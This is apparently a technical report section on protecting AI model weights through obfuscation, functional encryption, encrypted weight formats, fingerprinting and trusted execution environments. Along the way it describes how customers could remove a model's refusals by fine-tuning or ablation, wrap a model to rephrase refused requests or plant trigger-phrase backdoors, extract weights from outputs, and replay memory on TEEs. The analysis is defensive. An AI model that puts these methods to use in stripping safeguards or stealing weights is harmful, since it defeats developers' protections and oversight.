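### What obfuscation can and cannot hide

Since at least 1976, according to Jain, Lin and Sahai's *Indistinguishability obfuscation*, cryptographers have looked for a "one-way compiler", which translates programs into equivalent but incomprehensible ones. Ideally, having the obfuscated program would reveal no more than black-box access to the original. A customer with an obfuscated neural network on its own computer could then learn only what it could have learned by querying the owner's server.

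Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2001) proved in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* that no method can achieve this for every program. Their counterexample, in simplified form, is a program that contains two long random passwords, a and b, and a secret. If the input is a, the program returns b. If the input is the code of another program Q, it runs Q on a and reveals the secret if Q returns b. Someone with black-box access has no realistic chance of guessing a or writing a Q that passes this test. But someone who holds the program's code, however scrambled, can give the program its own code as input. That code returns b when run on a, so the program reveals the secret.

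Ordinary neural networks don't contain traps like this, so the theorem doesn't prove that they can't be obfuscated. It does mean that an owner can't rely on a general-purpose method for the ideal guarantee, because no method can give that guarantee for every program.

Barak and colleagues also proposed a weaker notion, indistinguishability obfuscation (iO). Hsieh, Jain and Lin (2025) define it for circuits, which are programs written as networks of elementary operations. If two circuits C₀ and C₁ have the same size and C₀(x) = C₁(x) for every input x, then no efficient observer can tell their obfuscated versions apart:

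iO(C₀) ≈ iO(C₁).

Indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) seems at first to do very little to protect the weights. Swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with their connections, leaves every output unchanged. iO guarantees that nobody can tell which order the owner started from, but either order would be equally useful to a thief.

More usefully, the definition implies that the obfuscated network hides its weights at least as well as any other program Q that computes the same function and has the same size. This is because the obfuscated network is indistinguishable from an obfuscated Q, which can't reveal more than Q does. So if some such Q doesn't expose usable weights, neither does the obfuscated network. If Q is longer than the network, the owner can pad the network with idle operations before obfuscating it. iO therefore hides the weights as well as the best possible way of writing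 the network down, but nobody has shown how much protection that gives a language model.

### From functional encryption to obfuscation

Ananth and Jain, and separately Bitansky and Vaikuntanathan, showed in 2015 that functional encryption for general circuits can be used to build indistinguishability obfuscation (iO). Suegami (2025) sketches the conversion in *Talk about Diamond iO at the Obfuscation workshop*. The obfuscated program starts with a ciphertext that contains the circuit C but none of the input x. For each bit of x, a function key turns the current ciphertext into a new one with that bit added. After the last bit, a final key returns C(x). The person running the program chooses the bits, so the program works on any input, but the circuit stays encrypted throughout.

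This is difficult because decryption with every function key except the last has to run the encryption algorithm. The encryption must also stay short, or the work multiplies from one bit to the next. In 2021, Jain, Lin and Sahai obtained iO from well-founded assumptions. A version they published in 2022 needs three assumptions. The first is related to the Diffie–Hellman assumption for groups with pairings, and it alone makes the construction vulnerable to quantum computers. The second is that linear equations are hard to solve when a small share of the answers are wrong. The third concerns generators of random-looking bits in which each output bit depends on only a few input bits.

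Diamond iO, the lattice-based design from the previous section, replaces the nested encryptions with matrix multiplication. The obfuscated program contains two matrices for each position in the input, one for 0 and one for 1. To insert an input, the customer starts from a given vector and multiplies it by the matrix for each bit in turn. A program with L input bits needs only 2L of these matrices to cover all 2^L inputs. Suegami and colleagues estimate that this makes the conversion from functional encryption to obfuscation at least 2¹¹⁸ times as fast as the earlier method, but the functional encryption itself remains the bottleneck.

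Zero Knowledge reports six hours and 50 gigabytes for a 4-bit circuit, but a circuit that small can be obfuscated without cryptography. If it reads four bits, it has 16 possible inputs, and a table of 16 answers computes the same function and reveals nothing about how the original circuit worked. Tables become infeasible at around 64 bits, which is the project's goal for 2026. PSE, the Ethereum Foundation group behind the project, describes that goal as the first practical iO "beyond lookup-table scale".

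Even the 4-bit figure may overstate what the technology can do. Suegami said in July 2025 that the implementation supported only linear operations in one of its central steps, encrypted a built-in key instead of the whole circuit, and lacked the hash computation that turns the team's weaker form of obfuscation into full iO. The team had also found that one component could not be proven secure, and warned that its security parameters might be too optimistic.

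### Have the assumptions held?

Diamond iO depends on three assumptions. The best established is learning with errors (LWE), on which Abdalla and colleagues based the second version of their inner-product scheme. The podcast Security Cryptography Whatever said that a claimed quantum attack on a problem related to LWE alarmed cryptographers for about a week in summer 2026, and later added that the attack appeared to be faulty.

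A second assumption, private-coin evasive LWE, is much more doubtful. Diamond iO gives the customer short matrices K such that B·K = P, where P is another matrix. The assumption is that if the products SB and SP, with S secret and small errors added, look random to someone without K, then SB still looks random to someone who has K. "Private-coin" means that some of the random choices behind the matrices stay secret. *Simple and General Counterexamples for Private-Coin Evasive LWE* (2025) gives a counterexample to every known variant of this assumption and questions the design philosophy behind it. *Zeroizing attacks against evasive and circular evasive LWE* describes further attacks, including one on a related assumption that cryptographers had widely considered safer.

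These results don't show how to break Diamond iO. A counterexample can use matrices chosen specifically to make the assumption fail, and Suegami argues that designers can block the known attacks by adding a rounding step or by fixing one component to an honestly designed version. But a security proof that relies on a false assumption doesn't establish that the design is secure. The design needs a narrower assumption that withstands attacks, and so far the main argument for such assumptions is that they avoid the known ones.

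Diamond iO introduces the final assumption, all-product LWE. Suegami and colleagues explain why one known attack on similar constructions doesn't apply to it. Outside scrutiny is at an early stage, and PSE's roadmap lists academic work on attacking both newer assumptions among the project's later tasks for 2026. An owner who released a model protected this way would be relying on assumptions that few people have tried to break to protect valuable weights.

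### Neural networks that have run under functional encryption

Researchers have run small neural networks under functional encryption, but the best-known prototypes protect the user's input and not the weights, which the party running the network knows. A typical use would be an email server that sorts encrypted messages into spam and non-spam without reading them.

The prototype by Dufour-Sans and colleagues, mentioned in the previous section, correctly classified 97.54% of the images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Ryffel and colleagues extended this work with 60,000 computer-generated, 784-pixel images of digits in two fonts. The encrypted part of the network produces ten scores. It has 40 hidden neurons, each of which squares its weighted sum. Further layers, which run on unencrypted data, turn the scores into a decision.

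Most of the engineering went into avoiding pairings, which are slow. A general quadratic function of 784 pixels would need about 1.2 million pairings. The scheme lets anyone compute weighted sums of encrypted values, so the server first compresses the encrypted image to 40 encrypted numbers, and then needs only 80 pairings for all ten scores. Ryffel and colleagues also rounded weights and pixels to 4 bits, which kept the scores small and the final search for the exponent fast. On an ordinary Intel Core i7 computer, encrypting an image took 12.1 seconds and evaluating it took 2.97 seconds. Accuracy was over 97.7%.

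The ten readable scores revealed the font as well as the digit. An adversary who trained a second network on them could identify the font with 93.5% accuracy, although the encrypted part had been trained only to recognise digits. Ryffel and colleagues then cut the number of scores and trained the network to defeat such an adversary. Afterwards, ten other standard methods identified the font only 52.5% to 58.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This defence works only for sensitive features that the designer thinks of in advance.

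*Fully Encrypted Machine Learning Protocol using Functional Encryption*, by Hong, Kim and colleagues, describes a protocol that keeps the outputs of the middle layers encrypted. Normally, decrypting with a function key gives a readable result, so no second encrypted layer can follow. Here, the key for each layer f except the last computes Enc(f(x)) instead of f(x), which gives the next layer a fresh ciphertext, and only the last key gives a readable answer. Secret random transformations, which the next layer's key undoes, disguise the values passed between layers.

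Functional encryption is very slow, even for tiny networks. Hong and colleagues timed a two-layer network on a server with an Intel Xeon processor. With one input value, generating the keys took 0.55 hours and evaluating the network took 0.58 hours. With six input values, the largest size they timed, each step took about four hours. That network squares six weighted sums of the inputs and then squares a weighted sum of the results, so it has 6 × 6 + 6 = 42 weights.

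| Prototype | Network under encryption | Accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dufour-Sans and colleagues | Quadratic network for handwritten digits | 97.54% | A few seconds each for encryption and decryption |
| Ryffel and colleagues | 784 pixels, 40 hidden neurons, 10 scores | Over 97.7% | 12.1 seconds to encrypt, 2.97 seconds to evaluate |
| Hong and colleagues | Two layers, at most 6 inputs | Not applicable, as the timing test used random weights | About 1 second to encrypt, 4 hours to evaluate |

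The encrypted part of Ryffel and colleagues' network has about 31,800 weights. The largest Llama-3 model that FAR.AI's researchers fine-tuned has 405 billion, nearly 13 million times as many. A language model also has dozens of layers and must run again for each token it generates. Hong and colleagues' more thorough encryption is even further from being practical for a language model. When they went from five inputs to six, evaluation time grew roughly with the square of the number of inputs. At that rate of growth, evaluating a single 784-pixel image would take nearly eight years.

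An owner also could not protect the weights simply by swapping their role with the input's. The network of Ryffel and colleagues is quadratic in the pixels but cubic in the weights, because computing each score involves squaring a sum of first-layer weights and multiplying the result by a second-layer weight. A quadratic scheme could handle it only if the owner left one layer readable or encrypted precomputed products of weights. Every image would also need new keys.

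### What a key holder can still change

Functional encryption does prevent one kind of tampering, in which someone turns a key for f into a key for an altered function f′ that reveals more about the encrypted data. Suppose two messages satisfy f(m₀) = f(m₁) but f′(m₀) ≠ f′(m₁). In the security game, an adversary may request the key for f and must then work out which of the two messages was encrypted. If it could convert its key into one for f′, it could decrypt the challenge and identify the message, so a secure scheme must rule out the conversion.

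If no two messages give the same output under f but different outputs under f′, then f′(m) depends only on f(m). The key holder then doesn't need a new key, because it can compute f(m) and change the answer afterwards.

This result protects encrypted messages, so it has little bearing on a customer that encrypts its own inputs. The customer already knows those inputs and can run any other model on them. The secrecy of the weights is what would prevent the customer from fine-tuning the original network. Without the weights, it can't calculate how a small change to each one would affect the answers, as fine-tuning requires, or read the internal values that refusal ablation relies on. Function hiding would thus block the cheapest known ways to remove a model's safeguards.

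The customer could still wrap the network in software that rephrases a refused request and tries again, passes the request to a less restrictive model, or edits the answer. A wrapper can also add a backdoor without changing any weights, by returning a prepared answer whenever a trigger phrase appears. People who use the customer's service can't distinguish this from a backdoor inside the model. They also can't tell whether the customer used the function key at all or ran a cheaper model instead. Functional encryption guarantees what the key computes, but it doesn't prove to anyone else that a given answer was computed with the key.

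### Learning the model from its answers

Any system that returns useful outputs also gives the customer data they can use for model extraction. Cryptography can't prevent this, because the customer is supposed to receive those outputs.

A customer can reconstruct a small network from its outputs. Each score in the network of Ryffel and colleagues is a quadratic function of 784 pixels, with 308,505 coefficients. Even if a future version hid the function, a customer could encrypt 308,505 suitable images, record the scores and solve the linear equations for the coefficients. At the published speeds, this would take about 54 days on one computer, and less on several.

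Networks with more complicated activation functions are harder to extract. Many use a function that turns negative numbers into zero, so each hidden neuron switches on or off when its weighted sum crosses zero, and the slope of the network's output changes abruptly at that point. In the first layer, the size of the change in each input direction is proportional to one of the neuron's weights. An attacker can find these points, measure the changes, and use them to recover the network layer by layer. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020), Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov used this approach to extract a network of 100,000 weights in under an hour, with about 3 million queries.

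Nobody has published a comparable reconstruction of a whole large language model, but *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) recovered part of several. The last layer multiplies a list of h internal numbers by a table of weights to give a score to every possible next token. There are far more than h tokens, but their scores can vary in only h independent ways. An attacker who collects the scores for more than h prompts can count these ways to find h, then recover the table up to an unknown linear transformation. The attack cost less than $20 for two older OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, and did not reveal the other layers.

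Imitating a model is often more useful to a competitor than reconstructing it exactly. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers, and the new model gains some of the stronger one's abilities without having the same weights. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict using their models' answers to build competitors. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had seen evidence that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had distilled its models. Keeping the weights secret does not prevent distillation, because it requires only the answers.

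An obfuscated network would be easier to extract than one available only through black-box access, because a customer could query the program privately and the owner couldn't log the queries or close the account. The owner could build a query counter into the program, but the customer could save a copy before the first run and restore it whenever the counter ran out.

The owner could also make the program answer only inputs that carry the owner's signature. In *OML*, Cheng, Contente and colleagues propose releasing models in a format with this property, and suggest functional encryption, obfuscation and TEEs as possible ways to build it. Signing restores control over use, but the owner must sign every query. The version they implemented only detects misuse afterwards. Before giving a model to a customer, the owner trains it to return secret responses to secret prompts, with a different set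 for each copy. Inspectors then pose as ordinary users of the customer's service and try the prompts. If a response matches and the customer has not reported the query, the customer can lose a deposit. Inspectors cannot check a customer that uses the model only in-house, because there is no service for them to query.

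## Encrypting weights for authorised users

Until program obfuscation becomes practical, an owner can encrypt the weights with an ordinary cipher and give authorised users the key. Users decrypt the model once and then run it at normal speed, so this works even for models with tens of billions of weights. The schemes proposed so far differ mainly in how much of the model a key decrypts and whether users ever hold the decrypted weights.

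### Keys that follow a policy

Attribute-based encryption, the all-or-nothing special case of functional encryption, lets an owner encrypt a model once, without knowing who will later ask for it. Each user's key carries attributes, such as "hospital" or "licensed", and each ciphertext carries a policy that those attributes must satisfy. The policy usually stays readable. *SECNEURON* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a language model whose medical abilities are available only to users who satisfy "Institution = Hospital AND Licence = True".

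A standard construction enforces such a policy by splitting a secret. The owner picks a random number s and hides the content behind the mask g_T^(αs), where α belongs to the master secret key. For "hospital AND licensed", the owner splits s into s₁ + s₂ and ties s₁ to the hospital attribute and s₂ to the licence. Every user's key contains its own random number r. The hospital part of the key gives g_T^(r·s₁) and the licence part gives g_T^(r·s₂). Multiplying these gives g_T^(r·s), which the rest of the key converts into the mask. For an OR, the owner can tie the whole of s to each alternative instead of splitting it.

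The random number r, which differs between users' keys, prevents collusion. If an unlicensed hospital and a licensed software company pool their keys, which contain r and r′, they get g_T^(r·s₁ + r′·s₂), from which they can't recover the mask.

Attribute-based encryption uses pairings, which are too slow for encrypting billions of weights. Owners therefore encrypt the weights with AES, a fast standard cipher, and use attribute-based encryption only for the short AES keys.

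### Encrypting the whole model

Deep-Lock, which Alam and colleagues proposed in 2020, was an early scheme for locking an entire neural network. It derives a separate key for every weight from one master key, so the owner only has to give authorised users the master key. In tests on small image classifiers, using a wrong key reduced accuracy to chance, and decryption more than doubled the time per prediction. Alam and colleagues also reported that fine-tuning the locked network on a tenth of the training data did not improve its accuracy, but they did not describe their fine-tuning method.

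Newer schemes fit into the software that developers already use. *CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) extends Safetensors, a common file format for models. A Safetensors file starts with a readable header that lists the model's tables of weights, and the weights follow. CryptoTensors encrypts each table with its own random key, encrypts those keys with a master key, and adds the owner's digital signature to the header. The file can also contain rules about who may run the model and where. The user's software checks some of these rules, and a key server can check others before it releases the master key.

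Almost all of the added time is in loading the model. For the largest model that Zhu and colleagues tested, Qwen3-32B, loading took 108 seconds instead of 21 in the widely used Transformers software. Copying and converting data in memory probably took most of the extra time, since decryption took only about 14% of the loading time for a table they examined in detail. Once loaded, the model generated text as fast as before.

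### Locking one ability at a time

A hospital that receives the key to a whole language model also gets its ability to write code. SecNeuron, the system that Wang and colleagues built, tries to unlock a model's abilities separately:

1. **Scoring the neurons.** The owner runs sample data for each task through the model and records I(t, n), the average strength of neuron n's response to task t. The neuron's score for that task is S(t, n) = I(t, n) − λ · max I(t′, n), where t′ ranges over the other tasks and λ sets the penalty for responding to them. The owner selects the highest-scoring neurons until their scores add up to a chosen share of the total.
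2. **Sorting them into groups.** Some neurons are selected for several tasks. With two tasks, health and code, one group contains the neurons selected only for health, another those selected only for code, and another those selected for both. The unselected neurons form a group of their own. Each group gets a random AES key, so five tasks can require up to 32 keys.
3. **Attaching the policies.** Attribute-based encryption protects each group's key with a policy tree. The key for neurons shared by health and code is open to anyone authorised for health OR code, and authorisation for health may in turn require "hospital AND licensed".
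4. **Encrypting the neurons.** AES encrypts each neuron's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights.
5. **Decrypting and pruning.** Customers all download the same file, and each decrypts the groups that its attributes allow. The software then removes every neuron that is still encrypted, since its scrambled weights would ruin the model's other abilities. It recognises scrambled weights by their statistics. In some number formats they include absurdly large values, and in others they are spread evenly when trained weights would cluster. This test made no mistakes on any of the models.

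Encrypting OPT-6.7B, a model with 6.7 billion weights, took just over two minutes. Giving a customer another ability later requires a new 694-byte key but no change to the 6.4-gigabyte model file.

Wang and colleagues tested OPT, Galactica and Gemma-2 models with up to 30 billion weights on tasks such as health, email, code, mathematics and stories. They measured how often each model predicted the next token correctly. Their summary is that locking a task brings its accuracy below 25% and costs the authorised tasks less than 2%. The detailed results are less uniform:

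| Model | Task | Accuracy when unlocked | Accuracy when locked |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | Health | 47.2% | 25.7% |
| OPT-6.7B | Code | 71.7% | 24.8–25.0% |
| Gemma-2-27B | Health | 54.0% | 21.6–28.5% |
| Gemma-2-27B | Code | 82.0% | 36.7–50.8% |
| Gemma-2-27B | Mathematics | 86.4% | 47.0% |

The ranges arise because accuracy on a locked task depends on which other tasks are unlocked. With code locked, Gemma's accuracy on it was 36.7% when email was also locked and 50.8% when email was unlocked, probably because the two tasks share neurons. Authorised tasks lost up to about 4 percentage points.

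A model that predicts a third of the tokens correctly may still be useless for programming, because much of any text is easy to guess. In one example, the full Gemma model answered a prompt that could help build ransomware with working code, while the locked model produced nothing meaningful. On a collection of malicious code, locking the code task reduced accuracy from 59% to 15%. With the email task locked, attempts to extract personal details from its training data succeeded less than 5% of the time, down from about 30%.

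Wang and colleagues also prove that SecNeuron resists collusion, meaning that customers who pool their keys can't unlock a task that none of them has permission to use. The proof assumes that every task has enough neurons of its own that locking them disables the task. SecNeuron doesn't stop a customer authorised for health and another authorised for code from combining their copies, and a group whose permissions together cover every task can rebuild the original model.

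The proof also assumes that the owner uses AES correctly. SecNeuron runs AES in counter mode, which combines the weights with a random-looking stream that must never repeat. The published pseudocode starts the counter for neuron n at n, but the counter advances by one every 16 bytes. If the pseudocode is implemented literally, neighbouring neurons in the same group would share nearly all of their stream, and an attacker could cancel it out by combining their ciphertexts. Spacing the starting points further apart would prevent this.

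### Can a customer retrain what is locked?

According to Wang and colleagues, a customer would have to search through 2¹²⁸ possible keys to recover a locked ability. This applies to recovering the original weights, but a customer could instead train new ones. When SecNeuron locks one task, it removes only about 12% of the neurons in the layers it encrypts, and the customer can fine-tune everything that remains. The researchers did not test whether this fine-tuning would restore the locked ability.

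*PrivDNN* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2026) did test retraining, on image classifiers with a different kind of protection. The model's owner uses homomorphic encryption on a small set of important neurons in the first layers and never gives the customer the key. The owner selects these neurons one at a time, looking for the one whose encryption most harms unauthorised use and least harms authorised use. The customer runs the readable neurons normally and the encrypted neurons in encrypted form, then multiplies the encrypted results by a random number and sends them to the owner, who decrypts and returns them. The customer divides by the random number and finishes the computation.

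Encrypting only some neurons, instead of the whole network, cut the time one small network took to process a batch of 5,000 images from 5,647 seconds to 190. However, the owner has to take part in every batch, and a dishonest customer could send encrypted weights in place of results and have the owner decrypt them. Ren and colleagues propose that the owner mix the decrypted values with a secret layer of its own before returning them.

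Their attacker discards the encrypted weights and retrains the network on 1,000 labelled images. The results below are for a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes and originally had an accuracy of 90.2%:

| Share of the first two layers encrypted | Accuracy without the encrypted neurons | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55.9% | 83.6% |
| 75% | 24.9% | 58.2% |
| 100% | 9.8% | 30.2% |

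An attacker who trained a new network from scratch on the same 1,000 images reached 49.9%. The readable weights therefore helped an attacker substantially when half or three-quarters of the early neurons were encrypted, but did not help when all of them were. Encrypting the first two layers completely adds relatively little overhead because they contain less than 5% of the network's weights. Ren and colleagues accept that better attacks may appear.

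These figures may not apply to language models, but they show that low accuracy straight after locking does not reliably predict accuracy after retraining. A SecNeuron customer would also have far more than 1,000 examples for retraining. The code and health data in SecNeuron's own experiments came from public collections that anyone can download.

### Disguising the weights without a key

Some developers have tried to publish weights in a form that everyone can run but nobody can fine-tune. TaylorMLP, a scheme from 2024, does this with a Taylor series, which approximates a function near a chosen point z₀ by adding up powers of the distance from that point. Suppose part of a layer computes w·Act(z + b), where z is its input, Act is the activation function, and w and b are secret weights. The owner publishes z₀ and the coefficients

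Θₙ = w · Act⁽ⁿ⁾(z₀ + b) / n!,

where Act⁽ⁿ⁾ is the nth derivative of the activation function. Users get approximately the right answer from Θ₀ + Θ₁(z − z₀) + Θ₂(z − z₀)² + …. The extra terms typically make the model up to eight times slower, so the owner can give away the slow version and sell the fast one.

Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes*, broke the scheme with a simple observation. Every coefficient contains the same factor w, so dividing one by another removes it:

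(1! · Θ₁) / (2! · Θ₂) = Act⁽¹⁾(z₀ + b) / Act⁽²⁾(z₀ + b).

The attacker knows the left-hand side and the activation function, and can usually solve for z₀ + b. Subtracting z₀ gives b, and either coefficient then gives w. For example, suppose the activation function is u³, with z₀ = 1.5, b = 0.5 and w = 5. The owner publishes Θ₁ = 60 and Θ₂ = 30. The left-hand side is 60/60 = 1 and the right-hand side is 3u²/6u = u/2, so u = z₀ + b = 2. The attacker subtracts 1.5 to get b = 0.5 and divides 60 by 3u² = 12 to get w = 5.

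On six OPT and Llama-2 models with up to 13 billion weights, the attack recovered between 99.76% and 100% of the disguised weights to within 1% of their true values. It took less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor and cost at most $0.22. The few failures came from rounding errors.

TaylorMLP's designers had never stated precisely what their scheme was supposed to guarantee. Yang and colleagues propose three definitions for future schemes:

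- **Weight recovery:** nobody can compute weights close to the originals from the released version.
- **Efficient inference:** nobody can get the model's answers with less computation than the official procedure requires.
- **Weight indistinguishability:** given two models trained on the same data and the released version of one of them, nobody can tell which model it came from.

Security against weight recovery is the weakest of these guarantees, and a scheme without it normally lacks the other two. An attacker who recovers the weights can run the fast model, but recovery takes minutes, so it saves time only after enough queries.

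Indistinguishability, on the other hand, is too strong a requirement. The attacker has both original models and can run the released one, so it can compare their answers to tell which original the released model came from. A workable definition would have to require both originals to compute the same function, as indistinguishability obfuscation does.

### Open distribution with the owner's permission

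Cheng and colleagues propose OML (open-access, monetisable and loyal), which aims to make models work properly only on inputs that carry the owner's signature. Anyone should be able to download the model and run it locally, but the owner should be able to charge for each use and refuse uses that break the owner's rules. To get permission for an input x, the user sends the owner h(x), a cryptographic fingerprint that need not reveal x, and receives a signed token. The model should answer almost as well as the original with a valid token and noticeably worse without one.

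A program can restrict a model to authorised users by checking a token before it runs the model, but anyone who has the program can delete the check. Cheng and colleagues argue that indistinguishability obfuscation would prevent this. However, they assume without proof that some equivalent program exists in which the check can't be separated from the model.

They also calculate how many permitted answers would be enough for model extraction. An attacker can learn the model to within an error ε after a number of answers proportional to

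(d + log(1/δ)) / ε²,

where d measures the complexity of the family of models and δ is the acceptable chance of failure. The owner therefore has to limit the number of tokens. Halving the permitted error quadruples the number of answers in the formula.

Cheng and colleagues are candid about the weaknesses of each way to build OML today:

| Method | Slowdown | What they concede |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary software obfuscation, which makes code hard to read | Negligible | It has no proven security, and skilled reverse engineers will eventually undo it |
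| TEE that checks the token | Moderate | The owner has to trust the manufacturer, and side channels may leak |
| Homomorphic encryption, with the owner decrypting permitted answers | Often 1,000 to 100,000 times | It is infeasible for a full language model |
| A protected core surrounded by obfuscated software | Depends on the size of the core | It depends on the assumptions behind every part |
| Secret prompts and responses, or fingerprints, trained into the model | Almost none | It detects misuse only afterwards |

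They also write that large models can't use TEEs because no commercial GPU offers one, but Nvidia's H100 does.

In tests of the last method, a model with about 7 billion weights could hold around 1,000 fingerprints with almost no loss of accuracy, and when it held up to 2,000, at least half survived ordinary fine-tuning. A company that fails to report a share α of its queries passes n independent checks with probability (1 − α)ⁿ, so one that hides 10% has a 0.5% chance of passing 50 checks. But if the fingerprints leak, the company can filter them out.

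### Who can modify an encrypted model

Encryption alone does not stop people without the key from modifying a model. In counter mode, which SecNeuron uses, flipping a bit of the ciphertext flips the same bit of the decrypted weight. An attacker without the key can therefore reverse a weight's sign. An attacker who also knows the weight's value w can change it to any chosen value w′ by replacing the ciphertext c with c ⊕ w ⊕ w′, where ⊕ flips the bits of one number wherever the other has a 1. This is a realistic danger when the owner has fine-tuned a public model and left some of its layers unchanged, because those weights are public.

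CryptoTensors prevents such changes by signing the header and giving each table a checksum that nobody can forge without the key. But its loading software treats any file without encryption fields as an ordinary Safetensors file. An attacker who can replace the whole file can therefore substitute an unencrypted model, unless the user's software accepts only encrypted ones.

Key holders face no technical restriction once they have decrypted the weights. CryptoTensors keeps each decrypted table in ordinary memory, and Zhu and colleagues designed it to protect only against attackers without keys. A customer can save the readable weights as a new file, fine-tune them, remove the model's refusals by ablation and pass on the result without the owner's signature.

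The model's owner can't revoke access either. Wang and colleagues suggest that a device could switch off some of its model's abilities when a child uses it. This works if the device's owner wants the restriction and the child can't get the old key. But a customer who wants to keep an ability can go on using the old key or a decrypted copy of the neurons.

The key controls who can decrypt the weights, but not what happens to them afterwards. Wang and colleagues therefore suggest keeping the keys and the decrypted weights inside a TEE.

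## How trusted execution environments isolate and attest a program

An owner who sends encrypted weights to someone else's machine needs the TEE to keep the machine's operator from accessing the decrypted weights and to let the owner verify remotely which program is using them.

### Isolation from the operating system and hypervisor

A TEE uses hardware to stop the host from reading the memory of the programs and virtual machines it runs, as it normally could. *Hardware VM Isolation in the Cloud* explains that the hypervisor still decides when a protected virtual machine runs and how much memory it gets, but can't see or change the contents of that memory.

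Intel's SGX (Software Guard Extensions) isolates a single program, called an enclave, even from the operating system. Developers have to write or adapt the program for SGX. Intel's TDX (Trust Domain Extensions) and AMD's SEV-SNP isolate a whole virtual machine, including its operating system, so most existing software runs without changes.

SEV-SNP does this with a table that records the owner of each 4-kilobyte page of memory, according to AMD (2020). The owner may be the hypervisor, a particular virtual machine, or the AMD Secure Processor, a small separate controller on the same chip. Only the owner can write to a page. The processor checks the table when it translates a program's memory address into a physical one, and blocks the access if the page belongs to a different owner.

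Checking which virtual machine owns each page is not enough, because the hypervisor controls how the machine's addresses map to physical pages. Suppose a virtual machine stores data at its address A, which maps to physical page X. A malicious hypervisor could assign the machine a second page, Y, and remap A to it, so that the machine reads data it never wrote. To detect this, each page also carries a "validated" mark that only the virtual machine can set. The machine validated X when it started, but not Y, so the next access to A triggers an exception and the machine can shut itself down. This works only if the machine's software never validates the same address twice.

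Intel TDX puts Intel software called the TDX module between the hypervisor and the protected virtual machines. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)*, the module runs in an isolated range of memory and in its own processor mode. Arm's older TrustZone divides a chip into a normal and a secure "world". Arm's newer Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) adds protected virtual machines called realms. Hardware checks which world each memory page belongs to, and a small piece of firmware keeps the realms separate.

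### The memory encryption engine

Access checks inside the processor cannot stop someone from removing the memory chips and reading them elsewhere. An encryption engine in the memory controller therefore encrypts data as it leaves the processor and decrypts it as it returns. The data stays readable in the processor's registers and caches. Each SEV-SNP virtual machine has its own random key, which software cannot read. *Hardware VM Isolation in the Cloud* reports a total slowdown from SEV-SNP of about 4% on one set of standard benchmarks and 2% on two others.

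Intel's processors use a method called AES-XTS, which encrypts each 16-byte block P as

C = E(P ⊕ T) ⊕ T.

Here E is the AES cipher under the memory key, and T is a value computed from the block's address with a second key. Because T depends on the address, identical data at two addresses produces different ciphertexts. But the formula doesn't change over time, so the same data at the same address always gives the same ciphertext under a given key. Intel (2026) and AMD each confirm this for their own processors.

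This determinism lets someone who can watch the encrypted memory for long enough notice when a value recurs and build a dictionary of ciphertexts whose contents they know or can guess. Weights that stay in place after loading give an attacker little to compare, but programs handle cryptographic keys and intermediate results repeatedly. Determinism also lets an attacker save an old ciphertext and later restore it to the same address. The old ciphertext decrypts correctly, so the program reads out-of-date data. Preventing this attack, called replay, requires freshness.

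### How servers gave up freshness

The first SGX processors guaranteed freshness, but only for a small region of memory. They typically reserved 128 megabytes, of which programs could use about 96. The rest held an integrity tree.

The processor keeps a counter for every 64-byte line of memory and increases it at each write. It also stores a keyed checksum of the line and its counter. There are too many counters to fit on the chip, so they are kept in ordinary memory, where an attacker could roll them back along with the data. To prevent this, the processor protects each group of eight counters with another counter one level up, and repeats this until the top level is small enough to keep on the chip. An attacker who restores an old line would also have to restore its counter, each counter above that, and finally one inside the processor, which the attacker cannot access.

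The tree adds more overhead as memory grows. A read may require another read at each level to check the counters, and going from 128 megabytes to a terabyte, a factor of 8,192, adds four or five levels. When Intel brought SGX to its large Xeon servers in 2021, it replaced the tree with AES-XTS encryption, which allowed up to 512 gigabytes of enclave memory per processor. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) points out that TDX and SEV-SNP also encrypt large memories without freshness.

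The vendors' documents support claims of replay protection only for software attacks, although some papers state more generally that the hardware of these servers detects replay. Intel's 2026 paper lists protection against replay as "Yes" for software attacks and "No" for physical ones in both integrity modes. AMD's ownership table stops a hypervisor from writing old data back into a virtual machine's memory, but it doesn't check whether the data is old. SEV-SNP makes a cryptographic check only when the hypervisor moves a page to disk. The Secure Processor stores an authentication tag and verifies it when the page returns. The processor doesn't detect old data that comes from the memory chips themselves, and De Meulemeester and colleagues exploited this with a device that made new writes disappear.

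Intel's stronger mode, cryptographic integrity, adds a 28-bit checksum to each 64-byte line (the same paper also gives the length as 29 bits). The checksum covers the ciphertext and its address, so the processor can detect data that someone has altered or moved. A random change would go undetected about once in 268 million attempts. But the processor can't detect an old line returned to its old address with its old checksum, because the two still match.

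The weaker mode, logical integrity, uses only one bit per line to mark memory that belongs to a TEE. A hypervisor that tries to read such a line gets a fixed pattern. AMD's 2020 design, by contrast, lets the hypervisor read the ciphertext, so an attacker on those machines can watch for repeated values with software alone.

| Design | What it isolates | What the owner must trust besides the processor | Memory outside the chip |
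|---|---|---|---|
| Early Intel SGX | One program | The program and Intel's attestation software | Encrypted, with an integrity tree that detects replay |
| Server SGX | One program | The same | Encrypted deterministically, with optional checksums on newer processors and no physical replay protection |
| Intel TDX | A virtual machine | The TDX module, Intel's attestation software and everything inside the virtual machine | The same as server SGX |
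| AMD SEV-SNP | A virtual machine | The Secure Processor's firmware and everything inside the virtual machine | Encrypted deterministically, with an ownership table and no physical replay protection |
| Arm CCA | A virtual machine | The chip maker's firmware, the realm manager and everything inside the realm | Encrypted, with the chip maker deciding on further protection |

The processor and everything in the third column make up the trusted computing base. It is much larger for a virtual machine than for an enclave because it includes the guest's operating system, where a flaw anywhere could expose the weights.

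### Measuring what the machine loads

Isolation protects whatever program is inside, including a malicious one. A customer could start a protected virtual machine that simply decrypts the weights and writes them to a disk, so the owner needs evidence of what the customer loaded.

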